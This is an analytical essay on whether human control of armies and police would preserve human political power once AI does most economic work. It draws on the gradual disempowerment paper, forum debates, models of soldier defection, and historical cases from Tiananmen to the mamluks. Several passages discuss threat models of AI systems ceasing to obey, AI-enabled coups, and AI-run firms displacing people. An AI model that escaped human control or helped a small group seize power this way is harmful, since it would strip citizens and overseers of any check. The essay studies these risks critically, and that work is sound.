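# Would control of the military and police keep humans politically powerful after advanced AI?

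## What does the "we have the guns" objection claim?

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human participation in them, without a sudden takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents this as an alternative to the more familiar scenario in which AI turns on its makers. One reply is that people would still matter politically even if AI did nearly all the economic work, because people command the soldiers, the police and the state. "We have the guns" is a convenient label for this reply, not an established name. People have made the point in forum comments and rough notes, usually in passing and in varying words. The strength of the reply depends heavily on who "we" are and on what happens once machines do much of the work of soldiers and police.

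### The worry it answers

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why large institutions treat people tolerably well. One reason is that people deliberately steer them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The other is that institutions depend on people. Economies, governments and cultures have never been able to run without human labour and thought, so they have had to keep people alive, reasonably healthy and more or less willing to cooperate. This dependence is easy to overlook, they point out, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

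The economic case rests on two figures for the United States. Consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of GDP, and payments for labour have stayed near 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. So the economy consists largely of people making things for other people, and consumers have money to spend mainly because they can do useful work. If AI does that work better and more cheaply, wages stop being households' main source of money, and what households want no longer mainly determines what gets produced.

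Governments similarly need citizens to staff the administration, pay taxes and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need created much of the pressure that led states to build schools and extend political rights. They give the example of rentier states, whose governments live on oil revenue or other income from outside. These governments need their citizens less, so they have less reason to bargain with them, and they can use their income to buy the loyalty of elites and the military. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits would be in much the same position.

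None of this requires a plot by machines or anyone else. Firms that insist on human oversight lose business to firms that drop it, and states that rely on human administrators and soldiers fall behind states that don't. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people's loss of influence to compound, since companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend the money on shaping policy and public opinion. In the milder outcome, people are comfortable, perhaps richer than today, but have less and less influence. In the worse outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs even as measured economic output grows rapidly.

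One can dispute the economic half of this. People might always pay extra for a human nurse or violinist, which might keep labour valuable. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that this demand is unlikely to sustain labour's share of total income. Many other goods may also stay scarce and compete for the same money, and as the alternatives improve, people give up more by spending their time on human-made goods. The piece describes its arguments as varying in rigour, so the question is far from settled. But someone who makes the "guns" objection can accept that human labour will be worth almost nothing and still deny that humans will lose political power as a result.

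### The argument and its terms

Coercive force is the ability to make people comply by violence, arrest or a credible threat of either. In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber defined the state as a human community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. "Legitimate" means roughly that people accept the force as rightful. Private guards may use force, but only as far as the state allows. A country can meet this definition whether it is ruled by a junta or a parliament.

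A state exercises its monopoly on force through a security apparatus, meaning its military, police and intelligence services. The apparatus consists of enforcers, the individual soldiers, police and officials who must carry out an order for it to have any effect.

1. Whoever controls coercive force can tax, seize or shut down what others produce.
2. Humans control coercive force today.
3. Humans will go on controlling it after AI does most of the economic work.
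4. So humans will stay politically relevant, whatever their labour is worth.

The objection relies on the difference between two kinds of leverage. People can get concessions because they can withhold something others need, or because they can penalize those who refuse. Most of the leverage Kulveit and colleagues describe is the first kind: workers can stop working and taxpayers can stop paying. AI threatens this leverage by making what they withhold unnecessary. The power to penalize looks sturdier, because a tax inspector backed by police has leverage over a firm even if she is unproductive and the firm wants nothing from her.

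Few dispute that force can extract wealth, but it works less smoothly than the premise suggests. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the political scientist Margaret Levi, note that even basic functions such as tax collection rest on widespread voluntary compliance rather than constant coercion. It's unclear whether AI would make governments more or less dependent on that compliance. A government that taxed a few AI companies instead of millions of households would have far fewer taxpayers to coerce, but it might also depend on those companies to run essential systems. Troops can easily cut the power to a data centre, but operating it after capturing it would be harder.

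### Where people have made the case

The bluntest statement of the objection appears in a comment under *The benevolence of the butcher*, a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong. The title refers to Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest, not his benevolence. According to the essay, industrial capitalism raised living standards because owners needed workers. Machines made workers more productive but could produce nothing without them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI and robots able to do whatever a human worker can, would remove that need. In the essay's scenario, about 10,000 people own all the automated capital, trade among themselves and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had proposed taxing capital to pay everyone a basic income. According to the essay, that amounts to relying on the butcher's benevolence.

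The objection claims that nobody has to rely on companies being kind, because, as one commenter put it, "Typically states collect taxes using the threat of force." The state could tax capital or own it, and in a democracy the voters would keep formal power over the state. A later comment in the thread adds that capitalists depend on others too, since nearly everything they have is legal title plus an expectation that the police and courts will take their side in a dispute. This is a good answer to the essay, which had dismissed citizens' shares in an AGI fund as pieces of paper, because an owner's deed is also a piece of paper and is worth something only while someone with force behind them honours it.

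The reply in the thread was that such papers get their value from mutual need. A modern state can't kill most of its population, because it would collapse. Without that need, the institutions might continue for a while out of inertia, until the people at the top noticed what they could now get away with. The other side replied that power often persists without mutual need. Nothing physical forced people to obey kings, and a democracy in which labour was worth nothing still looked more stable than past monarchies, with fewer plausible challengers and a better way to handle succession.

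Neither side offered much evidence beyond historical analogy. The remark about taxes does show that redistribution doesn't depend on generous companies, but not that the people who command the military and police would choose to redistribute. For that, participants in the thread mostly rely on voting and on "checks and balances" that somebody would still have to design.

Tom Davidson, a researcher who works on AI and the concentration of power, makes a different argument about taxation in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes he wrote after a couple of days with the paper. He considers three cases. If AI systems earn no wages, all income comes from capital, which humans own. If they do earn wages, competition may push wages down to the cost of running the systems, since anyone can make more computing hardware quickly. And if AI systems earn more than that, humans can "easily tax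 that income at >50%" and distribute the proceeds to humans.

Davidson doesn't explain the threshold, but it follows from simple arithmetic. If AI systems earn a share *a* of all income and the tax rate is *t*, humans end up with 1 − *a*(1 − *t*). As *a* approaches 1, the human share approaches *t*, so any rate above one half leaves humans with most of the income even if they earn almost none of it. Davidson doesn't mention guns, but a tax at that rate presupposes somebody who can enforce it. He also concedes that only a small fraction of people would own much capital and that these dynamics point strongly towards concentrated economic power among humans, but he denies that they would disempower everybody.

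Kulveit and colleagues had anticipated the appeal to taxes. If the state collects the wealth that AI generates and pays it out, citizens who used to fund the state will live on its payments. They will lose their economic leverage over the state, and it will gain leverage over them. The problem will then be to keep the state, rather than the economy, responsive to people when it needs them less. This seems right, and it doesn't contradict Davidson. He asks how much income humans as a group could keep, while the paper's argument is about the position of the people who receive it.

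### Three claims under one slogan

The meaning of "humans" shifts in both exchanges. The sentence "humans control coercive force" is true whether a whole electorate or one man controls it. The objection combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

The broadest claim is that control of force keeps humans above AI systems. Imagine that AI-run firms have bought up a country's farmland and water to build data centres, and food has become very expensive. The legislature orders the land returned. If the police can carry out the order, and can cut the power to any system that resists, then humans are still on top in the sense that matters here. Another commenter under *The benevolence of the butcher* reached a similar conclusion without any appeal to guns. Humanity would be a kind of king over stronger subjects, and many separate, sufficiently aligned AI systems might keep the king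 because the alternative was a war among themselves. (Alignment here means how far an AI system does what the people directing it intend. Kulveit and colleagues also use the word for how well a whole economy or state satisfies what people want.)

A stronger claim is that control of force lets citizens check their rulers. For example, a president might lose an election, refuse to leave office, and order the security forces to clear protesters from the capital. At present, the outcome depends partly on whether the forces obey, and their members are citizens who may have relatives in the crowd. The claim holds if ordinary people keep this kind of influence over the forces, or if courts and legislatures can stop the order by other means.

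The last claim is that control of force keeps governments more powerful than AI companies. Suppose a company whose models run most of a country's freight and banking refuses to pay a new tax and threatens to withdraw its service. The government sends marshals to the data centres. It wins if it can take over the machines or do without them. The commenter who raised the threat of force thought the government's position was fairly safe. They argued that defence contractors could in theory arm a private force and overthrow the US government today, but are nowhere near able to in practice, and that most of what stops them would still apply. Another commenter objected that one obstacle is the need to organise a great many people in secret, which an army of machines would remove.

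One of these claims can easily be true while another is false. If a dictator has an obedient robot army, the claim about AI systems is true, since a human gives every order and the machines carry it out, but the claim about citizens is false. He may have taken power through an AI-enabled coup, an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that uses AI in place of human helpers. A government can also nationalise its AI companies and then turn their systems on its own population, which puts the state above the companies but leaves it answerable to nobody. Or an elected government can remain fully answerable to its voters but still need a supplier's permission to use its weapons, because the supplier keeps the practical ability to disable them.

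The claims about political control among humans mostly depend on the claim that humans will control AI, rather than the reverse. If AI systems stopped obeying anyone, it would matter little whether voters could remove a president or a president could overrule a company, because their orders would have no effect. But human control of AI would not guarantee ordinary citizens any power, so even strong evidence that humans will stay in charge of AI is not yet evidence that most humans will have power.

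### The premise most in dispute

Of the three premises, the objection depends most on the claim that humans will keep controlling coercive force, which is also the most contested. People have long known that force can extract wealth, and we can observe that humans control force today. The claim that they will keep control is a forecast about institutions that will themselves be changing. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between states to push AI into the security apparatus, as it will everywhere else. Human control of force would then be subject to the same process it is supposed to guard against.

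Control can also mean either formal command, the legal right to give orders, or effective control, the ability to understand, shape and stop what is done under those orders. Kulveit and colleagues describe countries where humans are nominally sovereign, and even vote, while AI systems supply the advice, draft the laws and carry them out. Davidson finds it hard to see how the leaders of states and top AI companies could lose power unless their AI was misaligned. The two sides therefore disagree less about who will hold formal command than about how much effective control it will give them.

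The commenter who made the tax argument was more cautious about this premise than the slogan "we have the guns" suggests. The commenter conceded that militaries find it much harder to verify an AI product than a physical weapon, and that without alignment this "seems like a dealbreaker", since no military could use AI without risking a coup. With alignment, the commenter expected formal chains of command to matter far more than they do now, because machines would follow orders more reliably than human subordinates do. That would strengthen the claim that humans keep authority over AI systems. But it would also leave citizens less protected, since a subordinate's disobedience is sometimes all that stops a bad order from being carried out against them.

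## Why do rulers depend on soldiers and police, and what happens when they refuse?

A subordinate's disobedience can protect citizens only because no ruler can use much force alone. In his 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked why a few people can so easily govern a great many. He reasoned that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers can rely only on what people believe. He thought this held even for military despotisms. The sultan of Egypt could drive his ordinary subjects like cattle, but he had to lead his mamluks, the soldiers who kept him in power, "like men, by their opinion."

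On this account, rulers can't use fear or bribery to escape their dependence on soldiers and police. People look to a ruler for rewards only once they expect him to be in charge. A tyrant's own physical strength gives him little power, and the rest comes from what each person thinks of him or believes others think of him.

A few thousand organised people with weapons can often beat a far larger crowd that has neither weapons nor a plan, so Hume overstates the power of the governed. He partly admits this when he writes that a government is secure if belief in its benefits prevails among most people "or among those who have the force in their hands". A ruler whose soldiers and police believe in the government's benefits can do without the same belief among most people, at least for a while. So whether citizens can check their rulers depends a great deal on how closely the opinions of soldiers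 and police follow those of everyone else.

Hannah Arendt made a related argument in *On Violence* (1970). She used "power" to mean people's ability to act together, and "violence" to mean a person's use of implements that multiply his own strength. She argued that even a ruler who governs by torture needs power, because he depends on secret police and informers to work together for him. She allowed one exception, an army of robot soldiers, which would let a single man destroy whomever he pleased.

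Without such an army, enforcers have something close to a veto. Their refusal to carry out orders is called defection, and it can take forms less dramatic than mutiny. *Interacting with Security Forces* (Nennstiel, 2025), a review of research on disobedience, describes soldiers who stand by and watch a protest they were supposed to disperse, leave the force, criticise the government or publicly back its opponents. The quiet forms are less risky for an individual, because a commander can't always tell whether a policeman is refusing to make arrests or is just bad at it. The veto is collective, since one person's refusal blocks an order only if nobody else is willing to carry it out.

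### Guards who can remove the ruler

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. Gamal Abdel Nasser took power in Egypt with the help of fellow officers, so he had good reason to worry that other officers might overthrow him.

The political scientist Milan Svolik (2012) explains in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* how the dilemma gives soldiers political influence. Police and internal security agencies do the everyday work of repression in most dictatorships, but they lack the numbers, equipment and training to put down an uprising of tens of thousands of people. For that the ruler needs the army, and to make it useful he must give it weapons, money and privileges that it can also use against him, which is the moral hazard of the title. Keeping the army weak would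 reduce this danger but leave him exposed to an uprising.

Tunisia's presidents, Habib Bourguiba and then Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, chose to keep the army small, poorly equipped and out of politics, accepting a greater risk from mass protest. When some officers tried to take part in the ruling party's congress in 1979, Bourguiba stayed away and dismissed his defence minister. The policy lasted for decades, until protests that began in 2010 overwhelmed the police. According to Svolik, the army chief of staff, General Rachid Ammar, then defied an order to help the police, and Ben Ali fled. The army had little reason to save him because it had few privileges to lose.

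Cuban governments in the 1930s depended on the army to keep order. In 1936 President Miguel Mariano Gómez criticised the size of the military budget and vetoed a bill that would have given the army a larger role in rural schools. The army's chief of staff, Fulgencio Batista, asked Congress to impeach him. Congress expected a coup if it refused, so it impeached Gómez, and the next president did as the army wished.

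Between these extremes, rulers and soldiers bargain. Soldiers threaten to intervene, and governments defy them to find out whether they mean it. Pakistan's prime minister Nawaz Sharif forced out his army chief in 1998, soon after a landslide election victory. When he tried to dismiss the next chief, Pervez Musharraf, in 1999, Sharif's popularity had faded, and the army deposed him. *Contracting on Violence* (Svolik 2013) argues that soldiers should be most likely to intervene when the threat from the population is moderate. A ruler who faces little threat needs little help from the army, and one who faces a huge threat gives the army what it wants without a coup. Svolik's data on military interventions across many countries fit that prediction.

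Relying on secret police instead of the army doesn't fully solve the ruler's problem. In *Preventive Repression*, Dragu and Przeworski model the agencies that stop opponents from organising, and find that these agencies can also use their position to gain political influence at the ruler's expense.

Soldiers mostly use their influence for themselves rather than for citizens. They ask for larger budgets, legal immunity, control over promotions, and, in Egypt and Syria, businesses of their own. After Hosni Mubarak fell in 2011, Egypt's ruling military council proposed that it alone should control the armed forces' budget and approve any law that concerned them. Ordinary Egyptians could use very little of the great leverage that the country's enforcers had over its rulers.

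McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that the usual reasoning about strong armies is flawed because a large outside threat, which gives a ruler a reason to build a strong army, also makes that army safer to have. An officer who overthrows the government must then deal with whatever enemy the state was facing. He can enjoy power if that enemy is weak, but if it is strong he may lose the war, so he does better to stay loyal.

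In their model, an army with given resources stays loyal only when the outside threat is above a certain level, and extra resources raise that level. So a nervous ruler who tries to buy his generals' loyalty with a bigger budget can cause the coup he fears. The online appendix, *Additional Implications*, adds that an army that was loyal during a war may stop being loyal once it wins, which gives rulers a reason to leave their enemies undefeated. It also points out that generals usually know more about the threat than the ruler does and have reason to exaggerate it. Because the ruler knows this, he may ignore them when they are right.

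This is a good objection to the idea that a strong army is always a danger to its ruler, but it applies less to an army facing its own citizens. A foreign invader may destroy the army, whereas protesters usually want a different government and will still need soldiers afterwards. Paine builds on this difference in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*. Armies can betray a ruler by staging a coup or by failing to defend him. Paine argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact, and so have little motive to save the ruler. For citizens, an army's failure to defend the ruler is more useful than a coup because it can stop a crackdown without putting a general in power.

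Rulers have long tried to keep their enforcers loyal by choosing people who would lose everything if the regime fell. Saddam Hussein staffed Iraq's internal security services largely with men from Tikrit, his home town. Muammar Gaddafi gave Libya's most sensitive posts to relatives and fellow tribesmen. In Syria, the Assads favoured their own Alawite minority for decades. Svolik reasons that this gave Alawite officers cause to fear that they would all fall with the regime. McMahon and Slantchev add, in the appendix to their paper, that a ruler with no suitable group to recruit from can create one by giving officers a better life than they could have as civilians. Mubarak let Egypt's army run businesses for profit, including one that made Jeeps.

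### Why each soldier watches the others

Soldiers may all carry out an order that every one of them hates. A soldier who refuses alone goes to prison, and someone else carries out the order. If the whole regiment refuses, he is probably safe and the order fails. Each soldier's best choice therefore depends on what he expects the others to do, and their choices depend partly on what they expect him to do.

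A little algebra makes this clearer. Let *q* be the chance, in a soldier's own estimate, that enough others will refuse for the order to fail. If it does fail, he is better off by *b* for having refused, since he has killed nobody and needn't fear a trial under the next government. If the order goes ahead anyway, refusing costs him *c*, which may be his career or his life. He does better to refuse when *qb* > (1 − *q*)*c*, or equivalently when

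*q* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

If the punishment for refusing alone is nine times as bad as the gain from refusing together is good, a soldier needs to be more than 90 per cent sure that the others will refuse too. The same regiment can therefore all obey or all refuse, depending on what the soldiers expect each other to do. It can switch from one to the other without any soldier changing his view of the order.

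Some people will refuse whatever others do, because they couldn't live with having obeyed. If refusing is worth *d* to a soldier for its own sake, the confidence he needs falls to (*c* − *d*) / (*b* + *c*), and he needs none once *d* exceeds *c*. Even a few such people can have a large effect, because others can follow them. Suppose one of ten battalion commanders will refuse alone, another will refuse if one person already has, a third if two have, and so on up to the last, who needs to see nine. All ten end up refusing. If the commander who needed one companion is replaced by somebody who needs two, the group's average opinion barely changes, but the first commander refuses alone and the other nine obey.

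This is one reason outsiders, and probably officers too, find it so hard to predict what an army will do. It also explains much of what both sides do during an uprising. Protesters try to show soldiers that others are wavering and that the regime may not last. Nennstiel describes Czechoslovak civilians arguing with the invading troops in 1968, and more recent movements in Belarus and Myanmar that contacted soldiers through encrypted messaging. Some opposition movements have promised soldiers that they will keep their careers or escape prosecution if they stop supporting the government. Such promises raise *b* if soldiers believe them. Governments tell troops that the protesters are violent or work for foreigners, which lowers *d*, and harsh punishment raises *c*.

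Some evidence suggests that forces respond to who seems likely to win. Peace Science Digest's *Does Security Force Fragmentation Make Defections More or Less Likely?* summarises a 2020 study by Christoph Dworschak, which argues that soldiers defect when they expect an uprising to succeed. Many rulers divide their forces into separate organisations, and in Dworschak's account their reason for doing so affects those expectations. Dividing forces to prevent coups has a different effect from dividing them so that each can specialise. Marianne Dahl's *Military Defection* (2016) finds that defection is more likely where rulers have used many different methods to protect themselves from their own forces. She suggests this partly explains why regimes that look extremely stable can collapse quickly. Her finding may also reflect that rulers who distrust their soldiers often have good reason to.

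### What the record of campaigns can tell us

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) is the best-known attempt to measure the effect of defection. It covers 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006, nearly all of which aimed to bring down a regime, end a foreign occupation or secede. Stephan and Chenoweth counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. By this standard, 53 per cent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of violent ones.

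The researchers recorded defection as a yes or no. They counted it only if the security forces systematically stopped carrying out the regime's orders on a large scale, at any time up to the end of the campaign. Individual desertions and civil servants who changed sides didn't count. Among campaigns that governments met with violence, defection more than quadrupled the chances of success, after adjusting for factors such as foreign support, how democratic the government was, and how long the campaign lasted.

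The kind of regression they used normally measures changes in the odds of success, meaning the chance of success relative to the chance of failure. A campaign with a 25 per cent chance of success has odds of one to three. Quadrupling these gives four to three, or a chance of about 57 per cent (leaving partial successes aside), which is still a very large increase. Chenoweth and Stephan's later book, *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), looked at 80 nonviolent campaigns, and Nennstiel quotes its finding that major defections raise the likelihood of success "by nearly 60 percent". She also points out that some nonviolent campaigns have won without defections.

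A correlation like this can arise even if defection makes no difference. If soldiers desert governments that are about to fall, defection and success will occur together because both result from the government's weakness. The bandwagon account makes this likely. Each campaign appears in the data only once, in its peak year, so an army that split early and brought down a president looks the same as one that changed sides on his last day in power. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that leaving out the order of events limits them to tentative causal claims. Some other cause, such as a bankrupt treasury that can't pay its troops, might also produce both the defection and the victory.

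Cases that seem clear, such as Tunisia, make it hard to believe that refusal has no effect. But if some soldiers and police refuse because the ruler already looks likely to fall, the true effect is smaller than fourfold, and nobody knows by how much.

The sample also often omits campaigns that troops crushed at the outset, because they left too little trace, and the authors call this the study's major limitation. The omission may have little effect on the estimated effect of defection, since adding cases in which soldiers obeyed and the campaign failed would tend to strengthen the association, but it matters a lot for estimating how often soldiers refuse. Dworschak (2023), who reproduced the book's results on nonviolence, examines this problem in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, where researchers overlook campaigns because they search where records are good.

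Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, report that Chenoweth and Stephan's book misstated some results in a way that favoured civil resistance, and that its findings don't survive modest changes to the statistical models. They conclude that the data give no clear support to the claim that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective than violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan had posted an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026. In August they replied with a working paper, listed on Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page, and described the evidence in its title as "surprisingly strong". The dispute is mainly about whether nonviolence works better than violence, not whether defection helps. But the findings on both questions come from the same data and similar models, so I would treat the book's 60 per cent as provisional and the fourfold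 figure as a rough indication.

Whether peaceful protest causes defection seems to depend on what counts as defection. Stephan and Chenoweth expected that it would, but they found no significant effect across the whole sample. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, suggest that lumping every kind of disloyalty together hid the pattern. They find that nonviolent campaigns make soldiers more likely to shirk, to criticise the regime or voice support for the opposition, and to withdraw their backing. Desertion and changing sides are more common when the opposition is violent. This makes sense, because soldiers can protect an unarmed crowd by doing nothing, but may get shot if they do nothing in a civil war.

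### Refusals that failed and refusals that worked

We can learn little from the statistics about who refuses or what happens in the decisive hours. Individual cases help, though they don't show how common each outcome is.

In May 1989, after weeks of student-led demonstrations, China's leaders prepared to impose martial law in Beijing. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, received an order to send his troops into the capital and refused to lead them. In a recording of his court martial, which became public in 2025, he told the judges that he thought the crisis was political and should be settled by political means, and that a commander who carried out such an order might go down in history as a criminal. The court sent him to prison for five years.

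After he refused, the army put other officers in charge of his troops, who were among those that opened fire on the night of 3 June. Crowds had blocked the first columns to approach the city in May, but the leadership had two weeks to regroup and brought in soldiers from across the country. The soldiers killed at least hundreds of people, and possibly many more. Several retired senior officers had also objected to sending in troops, to no effect.

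For Xu, *d* seems to have exceeded *c*. But he refused in front of only a few superiors, and the other commanders had no public sign that his example was spreading. The leadership could replace him before anyone followed. His case is the clearest evidence that one decent general may not be enough.

In Moscow two years later, coup plotters were much less able to count on their forces. On 19 August 1991, senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, detained President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home and sent tanks into the capital. Most units went where they were told. But Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, denounced the takeover from on top of a tank, and tens of thousands of people gathered around the Russian parliament. A battalion commander, Major Sergei Yevdokimov, moved some of his tanks to the defenders' side. Officers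 of the KGB's Alpha unit, which was supposed to lead an assault on the building, balked, senior army commanders hesitated, and the assault never took place. Three young men died in a clash with armoured vehicles. The defence minister withdrew the troops on 21 August, and the coup collapsed.

In this case the signals were public. Officers could see tanks with Russian flags outside the parliament, and another president was telling them that their orders were illegal. The plotters also hesitated, and it isn't clear that anyone gave a firm final order to attack. Officers later had good reason to describe their caution as principled refusal, so some of their accounts deserve skepticism. But delay was enough to prevent an attack, because each commander who waited made it less likely that the next would want to go first.

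In Bahrain in 2011, protesters had much less influence over the security forces. The royal family is Sunni and most citizens are Shia. The monarchy recruited its soldiers and police mainly from Sunnis, and many of the police came from countries such as Pakistan, Yemen, Syria and Jordan. When mass protests, largely but not only Shia, filled the Pearl Roundabout in the capital in February, the security forces shot at demonstrators, and no major unit changed sides. In March the government brought in troops from its neighbours and declared a state of emergency, and its forces cleared the roundabout. Svolik credits 1,200 Saudi soldiers with saving a crumbling monarchy, which may slightly overstate their role, since Bahrain's own forces did most of the repression. But their presence showed everyone, including any wavering soldiers or police, that the monarchy wasn't going to fall.

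A foreign policeman has no relatives among the protesters, may not speak their language well, and will probably lose his job and his right to live in the country if the government that hired him falls. In the terms used earlier, both *b* and *d* are small for him. Nennstiel notes that resistance movements find it especially hard to win over forces that are foreign to the population. Importing enforcers is expensive and does not make a ruler completely safe, because he comes to depend on whoever supplies them. But rulers used it to weaken the citizens' check long before they had any prospect of using machines.

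A refusal can succeed quickly when it comes from the right unit, as it did in Madagascar in 2025. Young people began protesting that September over water and power cuts, and the police and gendarmerie responded with violence that killed more than 20 people, by the United Nations' count. On 11 October, soldiers of CAPSAT, an army unit based near the capital, said they wouldn't shoot at protesters and called on others to disobey too. They escorted demonstrators into the main square. President Andry Rajoelina left the country within days. On 14 October, parliament voted to impeach him, and CAPSAT's Colonel Michael Randrianirina announced that the army was taking power. He was sworn in as president on 17 October.

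CAPSAT had also helped bring Rajoelina to power in 2009. The same unit could install a president and later remove him, which is a clear example of the guardianship dilemma. The protesters succeeded in getting rid of Rajoelina, but they didn't choose the colonel who replaced him.

Iran's protests began in late December 2025, when merchants in Tehran closed their shops over the collapse of the currency. They soon spread across the country, with calls for the end of the Islamic Republic. In January 2026 the authorities cut off the internet, and the security forces fired on crowds in many cities. The government acknowledged more than 3,000 deaths, and human rights groups reported considerably more. Some individuals may have refused orders without outsiders hearing of it, but no large unit publicly broke away, and the government was still in power when the protests subsided.

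In February 1979, by contrast, Iran's army declared itself neutral and the old regime fell. Having watched this happen, the Islamic Republic's founders built up the Revolutionary Guards alongside the regular army, and later a large volunteer militia, the Basij, under the Guards' command. Both forces select for commitment to the regime, and the Guards also have extensive business interests that depend on its survival. Their members are Iranians, unlike many of Bahrain's police, so sharing a nationality with the crowd isn't enough to make enforcers refuse. They are more likely to refuse if they also expect to have a future after the regime has gone.

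### How often does the check fail?

Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab reports that about 90 per cent of mass movements demanding democracy since 2010 have been defeated. That is far worse than the 53 per cent success rate for nonviolent campaigns in the older data, although the two figures cover different sets of movements and aren't directly comparable. The defeat rate also doesn't measure how often soldiers obey, because a movement can split or run out of supporters without any soldier having to decide whether to shoot. Nobody seems to have a good count of how often troops receive an order to fire on citizens and what share of them comply.

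Such a count would still miss the cases where the check works best. A president who expects his soldiers to refuse an order may never give it, so there would be no refusal to record. Ben Ali was partly in this position in Tunisia. He had kept his army weak because he feared what it might do to him, which left him with less force to use on Tunisians. The count would also miss the opposite effect, since people who expect the police to obey may stay home instead of protesting.

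A successful refusal isn't necessarily a win for citizens, either. *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation* (2017), an article by Chenoweth that Dawson College reposted, questions the familiar story that crowds of ordinary Egyptians compelled part of the regime to turn on the rest and bring about change. The army that let Mubarak fall in 2011 removed his elected successor in 2013. In Libya, Syria and Yemen, armies splintered and civil war followed. Enforcers can also use their veto against an elected government, as Sharif discovered. This complicates the "guns" objection, because armed humans' ability to refuse orders gives other humans some protection from tyrants but also gives armed humans a good deal of power over everyone else.

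I think the ability of soldiers and police to refuse orders is a real check on rulers, and people would be much worse off without it. It has ended some regimes that looked secure, and fear of it has probably restrained many more. But I'd put the odds of it saving a particular crowd at no better than even, and they look much worse against a government that has spent decades choosing and paying its enforcers to prevent such a refusal. Still, every one of these governments needed many people to cooperate. Rulers have so far had to keep those people loyal, and automated forces might let them manage with far fewer.

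## Have armed groups kept power without being economically productive?

In several countries, soldiers whom rulers depended on lived for centuries on what other people produced, and in Egypt they took over the state. The best-known cases are the Egyptian mamluks, the Ottoman janissaries, the Japanese samurai and the British in India. This history is the best support for the "guns" objection, because it suggests that humans could produce almost nothing and still claim a large share of what AI produces if they controlled coercive force. But these cases are famous partly because they lasted so long, so they show that such an arrangement is possible, not how often it works.

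### Slave soldiers who took the state

Hume thought a sultan had to lead his mamluks, who were slave soldiers, by their opinion. Dealers bought boys from the Turkic peoples of the steppe, and later from the Caucasus, and sold them in Egypt, where the boys converted to Islam, trained in barracks and gained their freedom as adults. Sultan al-Salih Ayyub built up a large mamluk regiment in the 1240s because he trusted it more than his other troops. He died in 1249, and within six months his mamluks had murdered his son and heir. Mamluk commanders ruled Egypt from 1250 to 1517.

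Egypt's mamluks lived off farmland, the state's main source of revenue (Fuess, *The Urgent Need for Cash*). Under the system described in *Land, Property Rights and Institutional Durability in Medieval Egypt* (Blaydes, 2018), a commander received the right to collect taxes from between one and ten villages. He typically kept about a third and spent the rest on the soldiers under him. He lived in Cairo, often far from his villages, and the state could take the grant back. In return, the mamluks fought, beating a Mongol army in 1260 and later driving the crusaders out of Syria. Egyptians therefore got protection for their taxes, but they had no say in how much they paid.

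Ordinary Egyptians had no relatives or patrons among these soldiers. Crowds sometimes rioted or attacked commanders' grain warehouses. The government sometimes negotiated, but it could also send in troops. *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (Blaydes and Chaney, 2011) argues that imported soldiers also weakened local notables, because a sultan who could buy an army abroad had less need to bargain with them.

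A mamluk couldn't pass his status or his villages to his sons, so he had a strong reason to turn public land into family property. Many did this through religious endowments, which the state found hard to confiscate. A commander would arrange to buy a piece of state land, use its income to endow a mosque or school, and name his descendants as administrators. Using land surveys from 1376 and 1480, Blaydes shows that land held purely as soldiers' grants fell from about 692,000 feddans to 65,000 (a feddan was roughly two-thirds of a hectare). About half of these properties became a mixture of grant and endowment, and another 18 per cent passed partly or wholly into endowments, with no soldiers' grant left.

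These figures probably overstate the army's loss. A mixed village might still have been mostly grant land, and the total area of all villages with some grant land barely changed, from about 834,000 feddans to 823,000. The sultan's own estates shrank by more than 60 per cent, even on the most cautious reading. But land assigned to the bureau that paid his personal troops grew from almost nothing to at least 336,000 feddans, so some of the missing land had probably just moved within the state.

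Blaydes argues that the loss of state land left the sultanate open to conquest. Plague, which killed much of the rural population from the 1340s onwards, probably weakened it too. The immediate cause of its fall was defeat by a better army. Ottoman troops with field guns and muskets beat the mamluk cavalry in Syria in 1516 and outside Cairo in 1517. The historian David Ayalon argued in the 1950s that the mamluks had neglected firearms because their status rested on horsemanship. Later historians think he exaggerated, since the last sultans cast cannon and raised units of musketeers.

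The mamluks survived the Ottoman conquest of Egypt because the Ottomans needed people who could keep order and collect taxes there. By the eighteenth century, mamluk households again ran much of the country. In 1811 the Ottoman governor, Muhammad Ali, invited the leading mamluks to a ceremony in Cairo's citadel, trapped them in a narrow lane as they left, and had his own troops shoot them.

### The janissaries' long retirement

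The janissaries began in the fourteenth century as the Ottoman sultan's own infantry. At first they were slaves, whom officials took as boys from Christian families, mainly in the Balkans. They drew wages from the treasury instead of collecting taxes from villages. By the eighteenth century most were freeborn Muslims, many did little soldiering, and people bought and sold the certificates that entitled a janissary to his pay. An EBSCO reference article describes them by then as "a near-parasite class of armed rentiers."

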